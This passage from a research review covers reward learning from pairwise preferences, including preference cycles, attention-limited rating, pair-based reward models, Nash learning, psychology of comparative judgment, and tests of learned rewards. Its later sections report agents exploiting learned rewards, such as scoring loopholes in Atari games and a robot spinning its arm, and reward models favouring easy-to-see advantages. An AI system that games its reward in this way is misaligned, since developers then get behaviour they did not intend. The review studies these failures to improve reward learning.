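Chawla and colleagues favour changing rankings as the explanation. They fitted a model that picks one of several rankings at random and then compares the items by that ranking's scores. It predicted unseen pairs better than a single ranking did in the moral dilemmas and the half-life task, but with little or no gain in the other two. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between placing Denver 3rd and 41st out of 50, which looks more like confusion about a fact than a conflict of values. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the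 fitted model had essentially one ranking, although the test had detected violations in those cases too. Changing rankings may therefore be only part of the explanation, and the researchers say they can't separate them from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

### Close differences and hidden ones

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an explanation that doesn't need several rankings. Raters may agree on what makes a response good but notice some differences more easily than others. Fluency and formatting take seconds to compare, while a subtle factual error may take an hour to find. Xing writes the log-odds that a rater prefers response i to response j as

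ℓ(i, j) = η(i, j) + β(i, j) · [R(i) − R(j)]

R is the value that a rater would give a response after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative and can differ from pair to pair, measures how strongly the difference in value affects the label. It is unrelated to the β in the first section, which sets the penalty for drifting. The default η covers influences that don't depend on quality, such as the order of the responses. The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of gathering information. Under that theory, β is the inverse of the cost. Xing presents the formula as a simplified model that the theory motivates but doesn't strictly imply.

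A pair can be hard to judge because the two answers are close in value or because the difference between them is hard to spot. If two birthday messages differ in value by 0.2 and raters see the whole difference (β = 1), the log-odds are 0.2 and 55% of raters pick the better one. If two medical answers differ by 4 but the reason is hard to spot (β = 0.05), the log-odds are also 0.2. The Bradley–Terry model treats both pairs as nearly tied, but the second matters far more to a developer because the worse medical answer could do harm.

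Xing proves that scores can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. For three responses, the condition is

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0

Score gaps always satisfy this condition, since each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. For the three raters, each term is log 2, or 0.69, and the sum is 2.08, so the condition fails. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the condition holds, and the fitted scores are the true values multiplied by β. It also holds if attention is equal and the default is itself a difference between two scores, such as a general liking for a familiar format. The fit is then exact, but the scores include the liking for the format, so meeting the condition doesn't prove that the scores measure quality.

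Unequal attention generally breaks the condition, and the resulting fit can rank responses wrongly even when most raters prefer the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C, perhaps because B directly contradicts C's error, but they struggle to see why A is better than either. The example has one free parameter, set here to 0.4.

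| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Raters who pick the better response | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

When all pairs are equally common, the fit gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. B scores highest because it wins 64% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%. The scores resemble those in the earlier example, but here the true values are known, and the best response does not get the highest score. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write responses whose advantages are easy to see.

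A more flexible model would not solve the underlying problem, because the labels don't contain enough information to separate value, attention and defaults. Without defaults, true values of 10, 9 and 0 would produce the same percentages as 2, 1 and 0 if the attention multipliers were 0.4, 0.04 and 0.22. Once defaults are included, any values fit, and C could even be the best response if strong defaults favoured A and B. Xing concludes that more labels, a larger network or a prior over rewards can't recover the true values without a further assumption.

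Assuming no defaults would already help in this example, because attention could then weaken a preference but not reverse it, and the majority on each pair would favor the better response. A developer with enough labels on all three pairs could read off the order A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry fit gets this order wrong because its scores are a compromise between the sizes of the majorities. But the training data for reward models rarely has enough labels on any one pair to determine its majority.

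Low attention also makes each label less informative. Suppose a developer knows that two responses differ in value by 1 and wants to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. The developer needs at least 4 labels when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1, according to Xing's bound. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough. Giving raters more time or better tools can therefore help more than hiring more raters.

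Response times might help to identify the hard pairs. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The response time gave a little information about the size of the difference (0.035 bits), whereas a single choice gave almost none (0.0001 bits). However, the differences were all visible. A rater who overlooks a factual error might decide quickly, and the experiment can't show whether response times would reveal the oversight.

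### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing also checked the cycle condition on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and pairs of language models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Any set of log-odds splits into a part that scores can match and a cyclic remainder, which here made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Chance variation produces some remainder even when a Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted scores. The simulated remainder averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of the simulations.

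Ignoring the cycles loses little information in practice. Xing proves that, when the log-odds are small, the information lost per comparison by using scores is about one eighth of the average squared remainder. For the three raters, this formula gives 0.087 bits, close to the exact loss of 0.082. For the Arena votes, it predicts 0.0038 bits, and the measured loss was 0.0034. After a rough correction for chance variation, about 0.0013 bits remain, around a sixtieth of the loss for the three raters. The evidence for cycles is also weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, because the probability of such a result arising by chance rises to 6% on the same pairs.

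Xing interprets the result as rejecting every possible score and as consistent with the attention model, but notes other explanations. The votes combine many people and prompts, so voters who are each consistent but disagree with one another could produce the same pattern. Careless voting could also produce it, because random flips make log-odds fail to add up even when everyone shares one ranking. Chawla and colleagues' test on language models avoids this last problem, since random flips alone can't cause a violation of its condition. Arena votes also rank whole models, and averaging over prompts may hide larger cycles among responses to a single prompt.

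### Scoring pairs instead of responses

A single score can't represent a cycle, so an alternative is to score pairs of responses. The most direct method is to show a language model both responses and train it to predict which one people prefer. This can represent any pairwise preferences, but it takes a separate run for every pair, so comparing 16 responses takes 120 runs instead of the 16 needed to score each one individually. The prediction can also depend on which response comes first.

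The general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems. It processes each response once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single one. In the simplest version there are two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds of preferring response i to response j are

s(i, j) = a(i) · b(j) − b(i) · a(j)

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the order of presentation has no effect. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a(i) − a(j), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

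Each response's two numbers can also be drawn as an arrow on a plane. One response beats another if the other's arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows of length 0.89, spaced a third of a turn apart, reproduce the three raters' cycle exactly, with each response preferred 67% of the time over the one it beats. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough numbers per response, the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences.

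On constructed cyclic preference data, the general preference model was almost always right, while Bradley–Terry models did no better than guessing. The general model also scored higher on the public benchmark RewardBench. But RewardBench tests separate pairs, which can't form a cycle, so this gain must have another cause, such as the model's greater flexibility.

This flexibility has limits. With two numbers per response, no response can beat all the members of a cycle. Their arrows would all have to lie within half a turn of the winner's arrow, and arrows confined to half a turn can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists make such a winner possible for some cycles, but that for any fixed length there are cycles that rule it out. They therefore add an ordinary score to the formula:

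s(i, j) = [r(i) − r(j)] + cyclic part

A response that everyone prefers can then have a high r, whatever the cyclic part is. The reported improvements on ordinary benchmarks are small, for instance 1.23% on RewardBench 2 with a small Google model. If cycles are as weak in ordinary preference data as in the Arena votes, the cyclic part may have little to add.

### Nash learning from human feedback

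A model that scores pairs can't tell a policy how good a response is on its own, so training needs a different objective. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make it a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the pair model estimates the probability that people would prefer one to the other. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

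maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. With the three raters, a policy that always gives the same response loses two thirds of the time to some other response. A policy that picks A, B or C with equal probability wins exactly half the time against any opponent. In training, the opponent can be a mixture of the current policy and the starting model, and the reward is the pair model's probability.

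This method is also less sensitive to small changes in the mix of raters. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three almost equally common types of people have preferences that together form a cycle. If 30.3% of people belong to one type and 34.8% to each of the others, one response gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the rest. A policy that maximizes the score without a penalty for drifting then gives only that response. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the policy switches entirely to another response. The Nash policy gives the three responses 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time, and these shares change gradually with the population.

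Real training includes a penalty, which makes the contrast less extreme. In the first case, the top two responses in the Nash mixture have Bradley–Terry scores about 0.06 apart. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, a policy that started with equal probabilities would give the higher-scoring response about 1.8 times as often as the other.

Mixing responses makes sense when a cycle reflects differences in taste, as it might with poems. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy gives a single response exactly when that response beats every other one. In Xing's example, A beats every other response, so Nash learning would select A, the correct answer, while the Bradley–Terry fit selects B. But if raters overlook an error so consistently that the majority prefers the wrong answer, an accurate pair model reproduces that preference, and the Nash policy may give the wrong answer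 some or all of the time.

### The price of flexibility

Munos and colleagues also argue that a pair model depends less on which comparisons are in the training set. With unlimited data, it learns each pair's win rate separately, so making one pair more common doesn't change its prediction for another. Bradley–Terry scores do change, as they did when A and B appeared twice as often. But with limited data, learning each pair separately is a disadvantage.

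Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, make this argument with a simplified example. There are K responses to a prompt, and n people compare each pair. The true preferences follow a score, with the probability of preferring i to j equal to ½ + r(i) − r(j). One estimator uses only the n labels for each pair. The other estimates a score for each response from all of its K − 1 comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is at most

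- √[log(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n] for separate pairs
- √[2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / nK²] for scores.

With 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and δ at 0.05, these limits are 25 and 4 percentage points. The ratio between them grows roughly as the square root of K. The largest error matters because training tends to push a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

The example favours scores because it assumes that the true preferences follow a score. If three of the responses form a cycle with two-to-one majorities, and nothing else separates them, scores miss those majorities by 17 percentage points however many labels there are. The upper limit on the error from estimating each pair separately falls below 17 points at 220 labels per pair. The method with the smaller worst-case error therefore depends on how strong the cycles are and how much data there is. The calculation also compares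 upper limits, so the actual errors may be closer together.

Like reward models, real pair models compute preferences from features of the text rather than learning every pair separately. The general preference model restricts these preferences further by giving each response a short list of numbers. In their main experiments, Formenti and colleagues used five such models, whose combined prediction disagreed with a language model judge on 24.3% of unseen comparisons. They did not train ordinary reward models on the same data, so the experiments don't show whether a single score would have led to fewer or smaller errors.

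## How people and animals judge relations beyond the range they know

Psychologists have studied comparisons for about a century. They developed some of the mathematics behind reward models and have tested how people and animals respond to magnitudes outside the range they were trained on.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

People who compare the same two things twice don't always give the same answer. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used this inconsistency to build a scale. Suppose a judge compares samples of handwriting. Each look at a sample produces an impression of its excellence, which varies around a typical value, and the judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions follow normal distributions, the gap between the typical values of samples 1 and 2 is

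S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the share of judgments that favour sample 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve (76% becomes 0.71). Each σ measures how much the impressions of a sample vary, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. A judge in a generous mood sees both samples as better than usual, which makes r positive. If a good sample makes the other look worse by contrast, r is negative.

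In the simplest version of the law, every σ is 1 and r is 0. The gap is then 1.41 times x₁₂, so a preference of 76% means a gap of 1. This version can give the wrong gap for ambiguous samples. If the impressions of one sample vary three times as much as those of the other, a true gap of 1 produces a preference of only 62%, and the simple version gives a gap of 0.45.

Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct", but it can still fail to fit the data. Ten samples give 45 pairs, and the simple version of the scale has only nine gaps to adjust to fit them all. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, he described the unit of measurement as "frankly subjective" and pointed to these checks of internal consistency.

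### Judging one thing at a time

Experiments on absolute identification suggest that people often compare items even when asked to rate each one separately. In these experiments, a person hears one tone at a time and has to name its place in a set, for example from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest.

People are surprisingly bad at identifying individual tones. *Relativity in Human Judgment* (Laming, 2025) describes a 1952 experiment in which Irwin Pollack played listeners tones between 100 and 8,000 Hz, about 25 seconds apart. Listeners made no errors with up to four different tones, but began to make errors with five. Even with 14 tones, their answers carried only as much information as perfect identification of five. Laming estimates that the same range contains about 2,000 just noticeable differences in pitch, so the limit doesn't come from an inability to hear the tones as different.

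Laming argued in 1984 that people judge each stimulus relative to its immediate context. In his account, a listener can tell only whether a tone is much lower than the last one, lower, equal, higher or much higher. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), developed the idea into a model in which the answer is roughly

correct answer for the previous tone + judged difference from the previous tone

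The listener confuses the latest difference between tones with earlier ones. This pulls answers towards the previous tone and pushes them away from tones further back, a pattern that experiments repeatedly find. In one experiment with 119 participants, doubling the spacing between tones improved accuracy only slightly. When one of ten tones came twice in a row, people named it correctly more than 98% of the time.

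Stewart and colleagues then gave 19 people false feedback on 5% of trials, telling them that the correct answer was one place higher or lower than it was. The error carried over to the next answer, which shifted by 0.57 places on average. The model predicts a shift of a full place, and the researchers suggest that the shift was smaller because people also remember something of earlier tones. The shift also occurred when the false feedback confirmed a wrong answer. This counts against another possible explanation, that people have fixed categories and adjust them when they learn of a mistake, because the feedback on those trials told listeners they were right.

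Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) argued in *Is absolute identification always relative?* that the model could predict people's greater accuracy after large jumps between tones only by fitting other results worse. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials, although it underestimates its size.

In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent tested the proposed process directly. They showed people lines of eight possible lengths, one at a time, and asked how many places each was from the previous one in order of length. People did this poorly, and their errors followed a different pattern from those in ordinary identification. When people matched a line to one of eight on the screen, their errors resembled those in identification, as expected if people identify lines by comparing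 them with remembered examples. Guest and colleagues saw slightly more evidence against a purely relative account than for it, but called the question contentious.

The dispute matters to anyone who collects ratings, because a rating may depend partly on what the rater saw just before. Laming suggests that an exam script's mark may depend on the script before it. He notes that exam scripts can't be used to test this because nobody knows their true marks, which is why psychologists use tones.

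### Choosing the larger of a new pair

An animal that earns food by choosing the larger of two circles could have learned to choose whichever is larger, or only that circles of about that size are good. To find out which, psychologists train it on sizes 4 and 5, for example, and then offer it 5 and 6. Many animals choose 6, even though 5 earned them food, a result called transposition.

In 1937, Kenneth Spence showed that an animal trained to choose the larger of two stimuli could also choose the larger of a new pair without any concept of "larger", so this behavior doesn't prove that the animal learned a relation. In his account, reward makes the animal approach the rewarded stimulus and, to a lesser degree, similar ones. Lack of reward makes it avoid the other stimulus and those similar to it. The animal then chooses the stimulus for which attraction most exceeds avoidance.

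Here is an example with invented numbers. Attraction peaks at 10 for size 5, avoidance peaks at 6 for size 4, and both fall off along a bell curve with a standard deviation of two sizes:

V(x) = 10 · e^(−(x − 5)²/8) − 6 · e^(−(x − 4)²/8)

| Size | Attraction | Avoidance | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 (no reward) | 8.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 (reward) | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
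| 7 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The animal prefers 5 to 4, as in training, and 6 to 5, as if it had learned to choose the larger one. Further from the training pair, it chooses the smaller of 6 and 7, and of 8 and 9. At still larger sizes, both values approach zero, so it has almost no preference. Where the reversal begins depends on the shape of the two curves.

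In Spence's theory, an animal scores each stimulus separately, as a reward model does. An animal whose score rose steadily with size would pass every test in the table, but the single pair used in training fits both that kind of score and the kind Spence proposed.

Experiments did find such reversals. *The rat's not for turning*, a review of research on inflexible behaviour, lists them among the findings that early relational theories could not easily explain.

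The net values also imply that the most attractive stimulus is not the one that earned the reward. In the example, the maximum lies just below size 6, on the side away from the unrewarded size. In 1959, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at light of one wavelength but not at light of another, and then showed them a range of wavelengths. They pecked most at a wavelength they had not seen in training, which was farther from the unrewarded wavelength than the rewarded one was. This effect, called peak shift, supports Spence's account because the pigeons saw only one light at a time and had no pair to compare.

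In peak shift, the strongest response goes to a stimulus that never earned a reward, which could mislead a trainer who looked only at the familiar stimuli. In Spence's account, this happens because the unrewarded stimulus lowers the value of everything near it. Without avoidance, the net value in the example would peak at size 5.

### Evidence that animals also learn relations

Spence's account doesn't explain everything either. Lazareva's *Transposition in pigeons* reports an experiment with six circles, numbered here 1 to 6 in order of size. Some pigeons learned one pair, others two or four. In one version of the four-pair training, birds earned a reward for choosing 1 over 2, 1 over 3, 4 over 6 and 5 over 6. The researchers then tested the birds on new pairs, including 3 and 4. Choosing 4 had always earned these birds a reward and choosing 3 never had, so a bird relying on past rewards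 should choose 4. A bird that had learned the relation should choose 3, because choosing the lower number was rewarded in every training pair.

The pigeons followed the relation more often as the number of training pairs rose from one to two to four. They also followed it more often when the two test circles differed greatly in size. Neither Spence's theory nor the existing relational theories predicted this combination of results.

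In a later review, *Relational Learning in a Context of Transposition* (2012), Lazareva concludes that past rewards undoubtedly influence an animal's choice, but so do two relational factors: how similar the two test stimuli are to each other, and how similar the test pair as a whole is to the training pair. Whether an animal has "learned the relation" may therefore have no yes-or-no answer. A simple explanation for the effect of extra training pairs is that each new pair rules out some of the rules based on absolute size that fit the others.

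### Transitive inference

Experiments on transitive inference test familiar stimuli in new pairs, whereas transposition experiments test new stimuli. An animal learns that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, and then has to choose between B and D. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* explains why researchers treat this pair as crucial. A always earns a reward and E never does, so an animal could choose correctly in any pair containing either of them by remembering that alone. B and D each earn a reward in one of their two training pairs, so reward history favours neither.

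The design came from research on children. Jean Piaget had assumed that children could not solve such problems until about age seven. As *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* recounts, later researchers suspected that younger children just forgot the pairs. They trained children thoroughly on four pairs of rods of different lengths, so that they could test them on rods that had been the longer one in one pair and the shorter one in another. Researchers have since reported transitive inference in monkeys, rats, fish and paper wasps.

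Making reward history misleading is a stricter test of whether subjects rely on it. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) first trained subjects only on the last pair of a seven-item list, in which F ranked above G. Subjects thus earned many rewards for choosing F before they saw any of the other items. A learner that tracked rewards should have kept overvaluing F, but both species learned the whole order. Monkeys with many sessions of experience came to expect new items to rank above F. People favoured F at first, then quickly stopped.

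Success still doesn't require reasoning of the form "B beats C and C beats D, so B beats D". Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, proved that a broad range of simple learners make the same choice. Suppose a learner computes its preference for item i over item j as

r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j)

where r is a rank for each item and c is a correction that it memorizes for one trained pair. Many combinations of ranks and corrections give all four training pairs a preference of 1. The learner could set every rank to zero and memorize everything, but then it would have no preference between B and D.

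Many standard training methods favour the solution with the smallest weights, a tendency called norm minimization. If the learner minimizes the sum of all the squared ranks and corrections, A to E get the ranks

0.6, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.6

and the corrections supply the rest. The learner prefers B to D by 0.4 although it has never seen them together. It uses ranks because each one helps with every pair that contains the item, whereas a correction helps with only one pair. The preference for A over C is 0.6, larger than for B over D, even though both pairs are two places apart. Animals too are typically more accurate near the ends of the order.

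The result depends on how the learner represents a pair. A learner that has only ranks gets the order automatically, as a reward model does, but one that represents each pair as a separate object, unrelated to the others, can't infer anything about B and D. Lippl and colleagues found that a mixture of the two representations is enough to infer the order. They also found, to their surprise, that neural networks that substantially change their internal representations during training do worse on this task, although such changes help on many others. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) uses the same combination of ranks and norm minimization to explain why training on linear regression supports transitive inference in transformers, the networks behind language models.

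*Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports neural networks that generalize perfectly and show several behaviours also seen in living subjects. People may solve the task differently, however. When many people did a version that required working memory, their behaviour ruled out, as a model of human reasoning, one class of networks with a particularly intuitive solution.

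An exception to the order can remove the inference. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) introduces a task with such an exception to examine how learners combine a general rule with memorized exceptions. In the example above, adding the pair "E beats A" would turn the order into a cycle, like those among human preferences. The solution with the smallest weights would then set every rank to zero and memorize all five pairs. The learner would still get every training pair right, but it would have to guess between B and D.

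Unreliable rewards may also prevent transitive inference, according to a preliminary study, *Probabilistic reinforcement precludes transitive inference*. Reward models, by contrast, tolerate random label errors well. However, none of these transitive inference experiments includes items beyond the ends of the order. A learner that stores one rank per item has no rank for a new item better than A, so it would need to compute one from some feature, such as size.

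### Extending a learned function

People can use such features to go beyond what they have seen. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, taught people to predict the length of a second bar from the length of a horizontal one. The second length was a linear, exponential or quadratic function of the first, depending on the group. The researchers then tested everyone on new lengths, some between the training lengths and others outside them.

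People extrapolated well beyond the training range, and their answers followed the general shape of the function, with some systematic errors. Recalling the closest example can't produce this. Suppose someone has learned that lengths 1 to 5 go with 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and then sees a bar of length 8. The closest example gives 25, a straight line through the last two examples gives 52, and the true function gives 64. DeLosh and colleagues found that the model that best explained people's answers learns individual examples but extends them along a straight line. This model gets the direction right but increasingly underestimates a curve that steepens.

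People's beliefs before training also affect how they extrapolate. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that people learned linear functions more easily than other functions that only rise or only fall. Even people who had learned the training function very well tended to fall back on prior knowledge when extrapolating, so their accuracy on familiar lengths gave little indication of how they would judge unfamiliar ones.

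### Comparative judgment in schools

Some schools and exam boards use comparisons to grade work that is hard to mark. Teachers or examiners read two essays at a time and decide which is better, and a statistical model turns their decisions into scores. In adaptive comparative judgment, software uses the results so far to choose the next pairs. It usually matches essays with similar scores, because those comparisons should be the most informative.

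The method has produced impressive reliability figures. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays, and reported a reliability of 0.97. The usual coefficient is

reliability = 1 − (estimated error variance / variance of the scores)

so 0.97 means that the model attributes only 3% of the variation in scores to error.

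Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment found that adaptive pairing can inflate this coefficient, and he examined the problem with Chris Wheadon in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015). Suppose, as an extreme example, that all the essays are equally good and judges decide by tossing a coin. After one round, half the essays have won and half have lost. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, no first-round loser can beat a first-round winner. A Bradley–Terry fit will push the two groups' estimated scores apart without limit, although the groups differ only by luck.

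With random pairing, about half of the later comparisons would be between the two groups, and each group would win half of those. After ten rounds, the first-round winners would have won about 59% of all comparisons between the groups. The gap in scores would have fallen to about 0.37 and would keep shrinking. Real software doesn't separate essays so strictly, but any rule that avoids apparently unequal pairs also avoids the comparisons most likely to show that an essay's early wins were luck. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which calls the method a "game-changing" innovation, also attributes the fault to the adaptive part of the algorithm, under certain conditions.

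Random pairing removes this source of inflation, but a high coefficient would still measure only how consistent the judgments are. Thurstone thought it safe to apply his law to a group of judges as long as prejudices for or against some element of the work didn't divide them. A prejudice they all share, such as a liking for long essays, wouldn't divide them and can even raise the reliability. It also matters who the judges are, since Whitehouse and Pollitt present evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level they are judging.

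Researchers need evidence from outside the comparisons to check whether the order is right. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes 150 exam essays that two separate groups of examiners compared, one using adaptive pairs and the other random pairs. The essays already had marks out of 40, which provide an independent check, although those marks also came from human judgment.

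## Reward functions tested on behaviour better than their training examples

To test a learned score above its training range, researchers need behaviour better than the training examples and a true score to compare with. Video games provide both, because the game records a score even if the learner isn't given it. Much of the early evidence therefore comes from games and simulated robots.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

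Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from poor play. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 games by a program at successive stages of its training and ranked the recordings by final score. They then hid the score and the number of lives, and trained a network to give a reward r to each moment of play. The predicted score of a clip is the sum of its rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the ranking:

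P(clip B ranks above clip A) = σ(sum of r over B − sum of r over A)

Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from the recordings. The clip from the better recording never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one, which favoured a reward that rises as the game progresses. They then trained a new agent to maximize the learned reward, without access to the game's own score.

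The researchers also tested the reward directly by comparing predicted and true scores for many recordings, including some far better than the best demonstration. Because the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, they rescaled the predictions and looked at how closely the two sets of scores rose together.

| Game | Best demonstration | Trained agent | Match between predicted and true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
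| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Good |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Good |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Good |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Good |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Good |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Weaker |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Weaker |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Weaker |

The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although these figures come from the best of three training runs. In Space Invaders, the predicted reward was highest at a moment when every alien had been destroyed, which happened in none of the demonstrations.

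An agent can outperform its demonstrator even when its learned reward is inaccurate. In Q*bert, the learned reward extrapolated poorly, but the agent still found a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won.

Simulated robots gave similarly mixed results. In the poorest set of demonstrations for a running robot called HalfCheetah, the best covered a distance of 12.5, and the agent that learned from them covered 46.9. With better demonstrations, which reached 89.9, the agent covered 143.4, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199.1. The agent with the poorest demonstrations copied their crawling gait and moved faster, rather than learning to run upright. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the agent covered only 7.3, while the best demonstration covered 54.6.

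Brown and colleagues also had crowd workers rank the Atari recordings, and the agent trained on these rankings still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Beam Rider, it performed about as well as it did with perfect rankings, although only 63% of the labels were correct. In Enduro, where 59% were correct, it scored almost nothing.

### Rankings made by adding noise

A second method, D-REX, needs no human rankings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate the demonstrator and then replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones. They assumed that the policy performs worse with more random actions, so they ranked recordings of its behaviour by the share of random actions and applied T-REX to the ranked recordings.

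D-REX's final agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. In Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Good players usually survive longer, so the learned reward might have been just a bonus for staying alive. To check this, the researchers trained other agents with a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX did better than these agents in every game except Pong.

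The ranking contains no example better than the imitated policy, so the network has to infer what better play looks like from examples that random actions made worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex settings. It also warns that a reward fixed before the agent starts training may be applied to situations absent from the demonstrations.

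Brown and colleagues prove that the agent will beat the demonstrator if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The return is the total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay. The term d measures how far the agent's behaviour is from the best possible behaviour, and e is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. If γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator has to fall short of the best return by more than 2. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat. But e includes errors in situations that no demonstration reached, so the theorem assumes that the reward extrapolates well and doesn't explain why it would.

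### Accurate rankings and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that learned rewards could rank unseen recordings well but still produce bad behaviour. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robots, with labels that always followed the true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

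| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. The learning algorithm had therefore optimised the reward it was given, and the reward was wrong. The recordings ranged from random movement to the behaviour of a fully trained policy, so the rewards failed on behaviour that was unfamiliar rather than better than their examples.

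In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it. The learned reward correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below successful reaches. But arm speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the training data, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The spinning arm moved so much faster than the arms in the recordings that this small weight counted for more than everything else in the learned reward.

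The feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Most recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, so moving further in that direction nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth.

Tien and colleagues call inputs that don't affect the true reward "distractor features". Removing distractors such as joint angles and speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because there the learned reward misused a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

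A larger network didn't reliably help either. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, where zero means that they are equivalent. On situations like those in the training data, the distance was 0.210 for a larger network and 0.233 for a smaller one. On situations that the trained policies reached, it was 0.707 for the larger network and 0.598 for the smaller one. Testing only on situations like the training data would have favoured the larger network, even though its reward was worse on the situations the policies reached. In the feeding task, noisy labels also made the reward more accurate on situations like the training data and less accurate on those the policy reached.

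HalfCheetah was easier, and with enough comparisons the learned reward was roughly right. The researchers attribute this to the true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed. This may also help explain why T-REX succeeded on the same robot, since going faster still earns more reward at speeds above those in the training examples.

### A score that keeps rising after quality peaks

Simple neural networks tend to continue a trend in a straight line, which would produce errors like the one with the spoon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks made of ReLU units, whose output is zero until the input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Far from the training data in any one direction, the units stop switching on or off, so the network's output becomes a straight line too.

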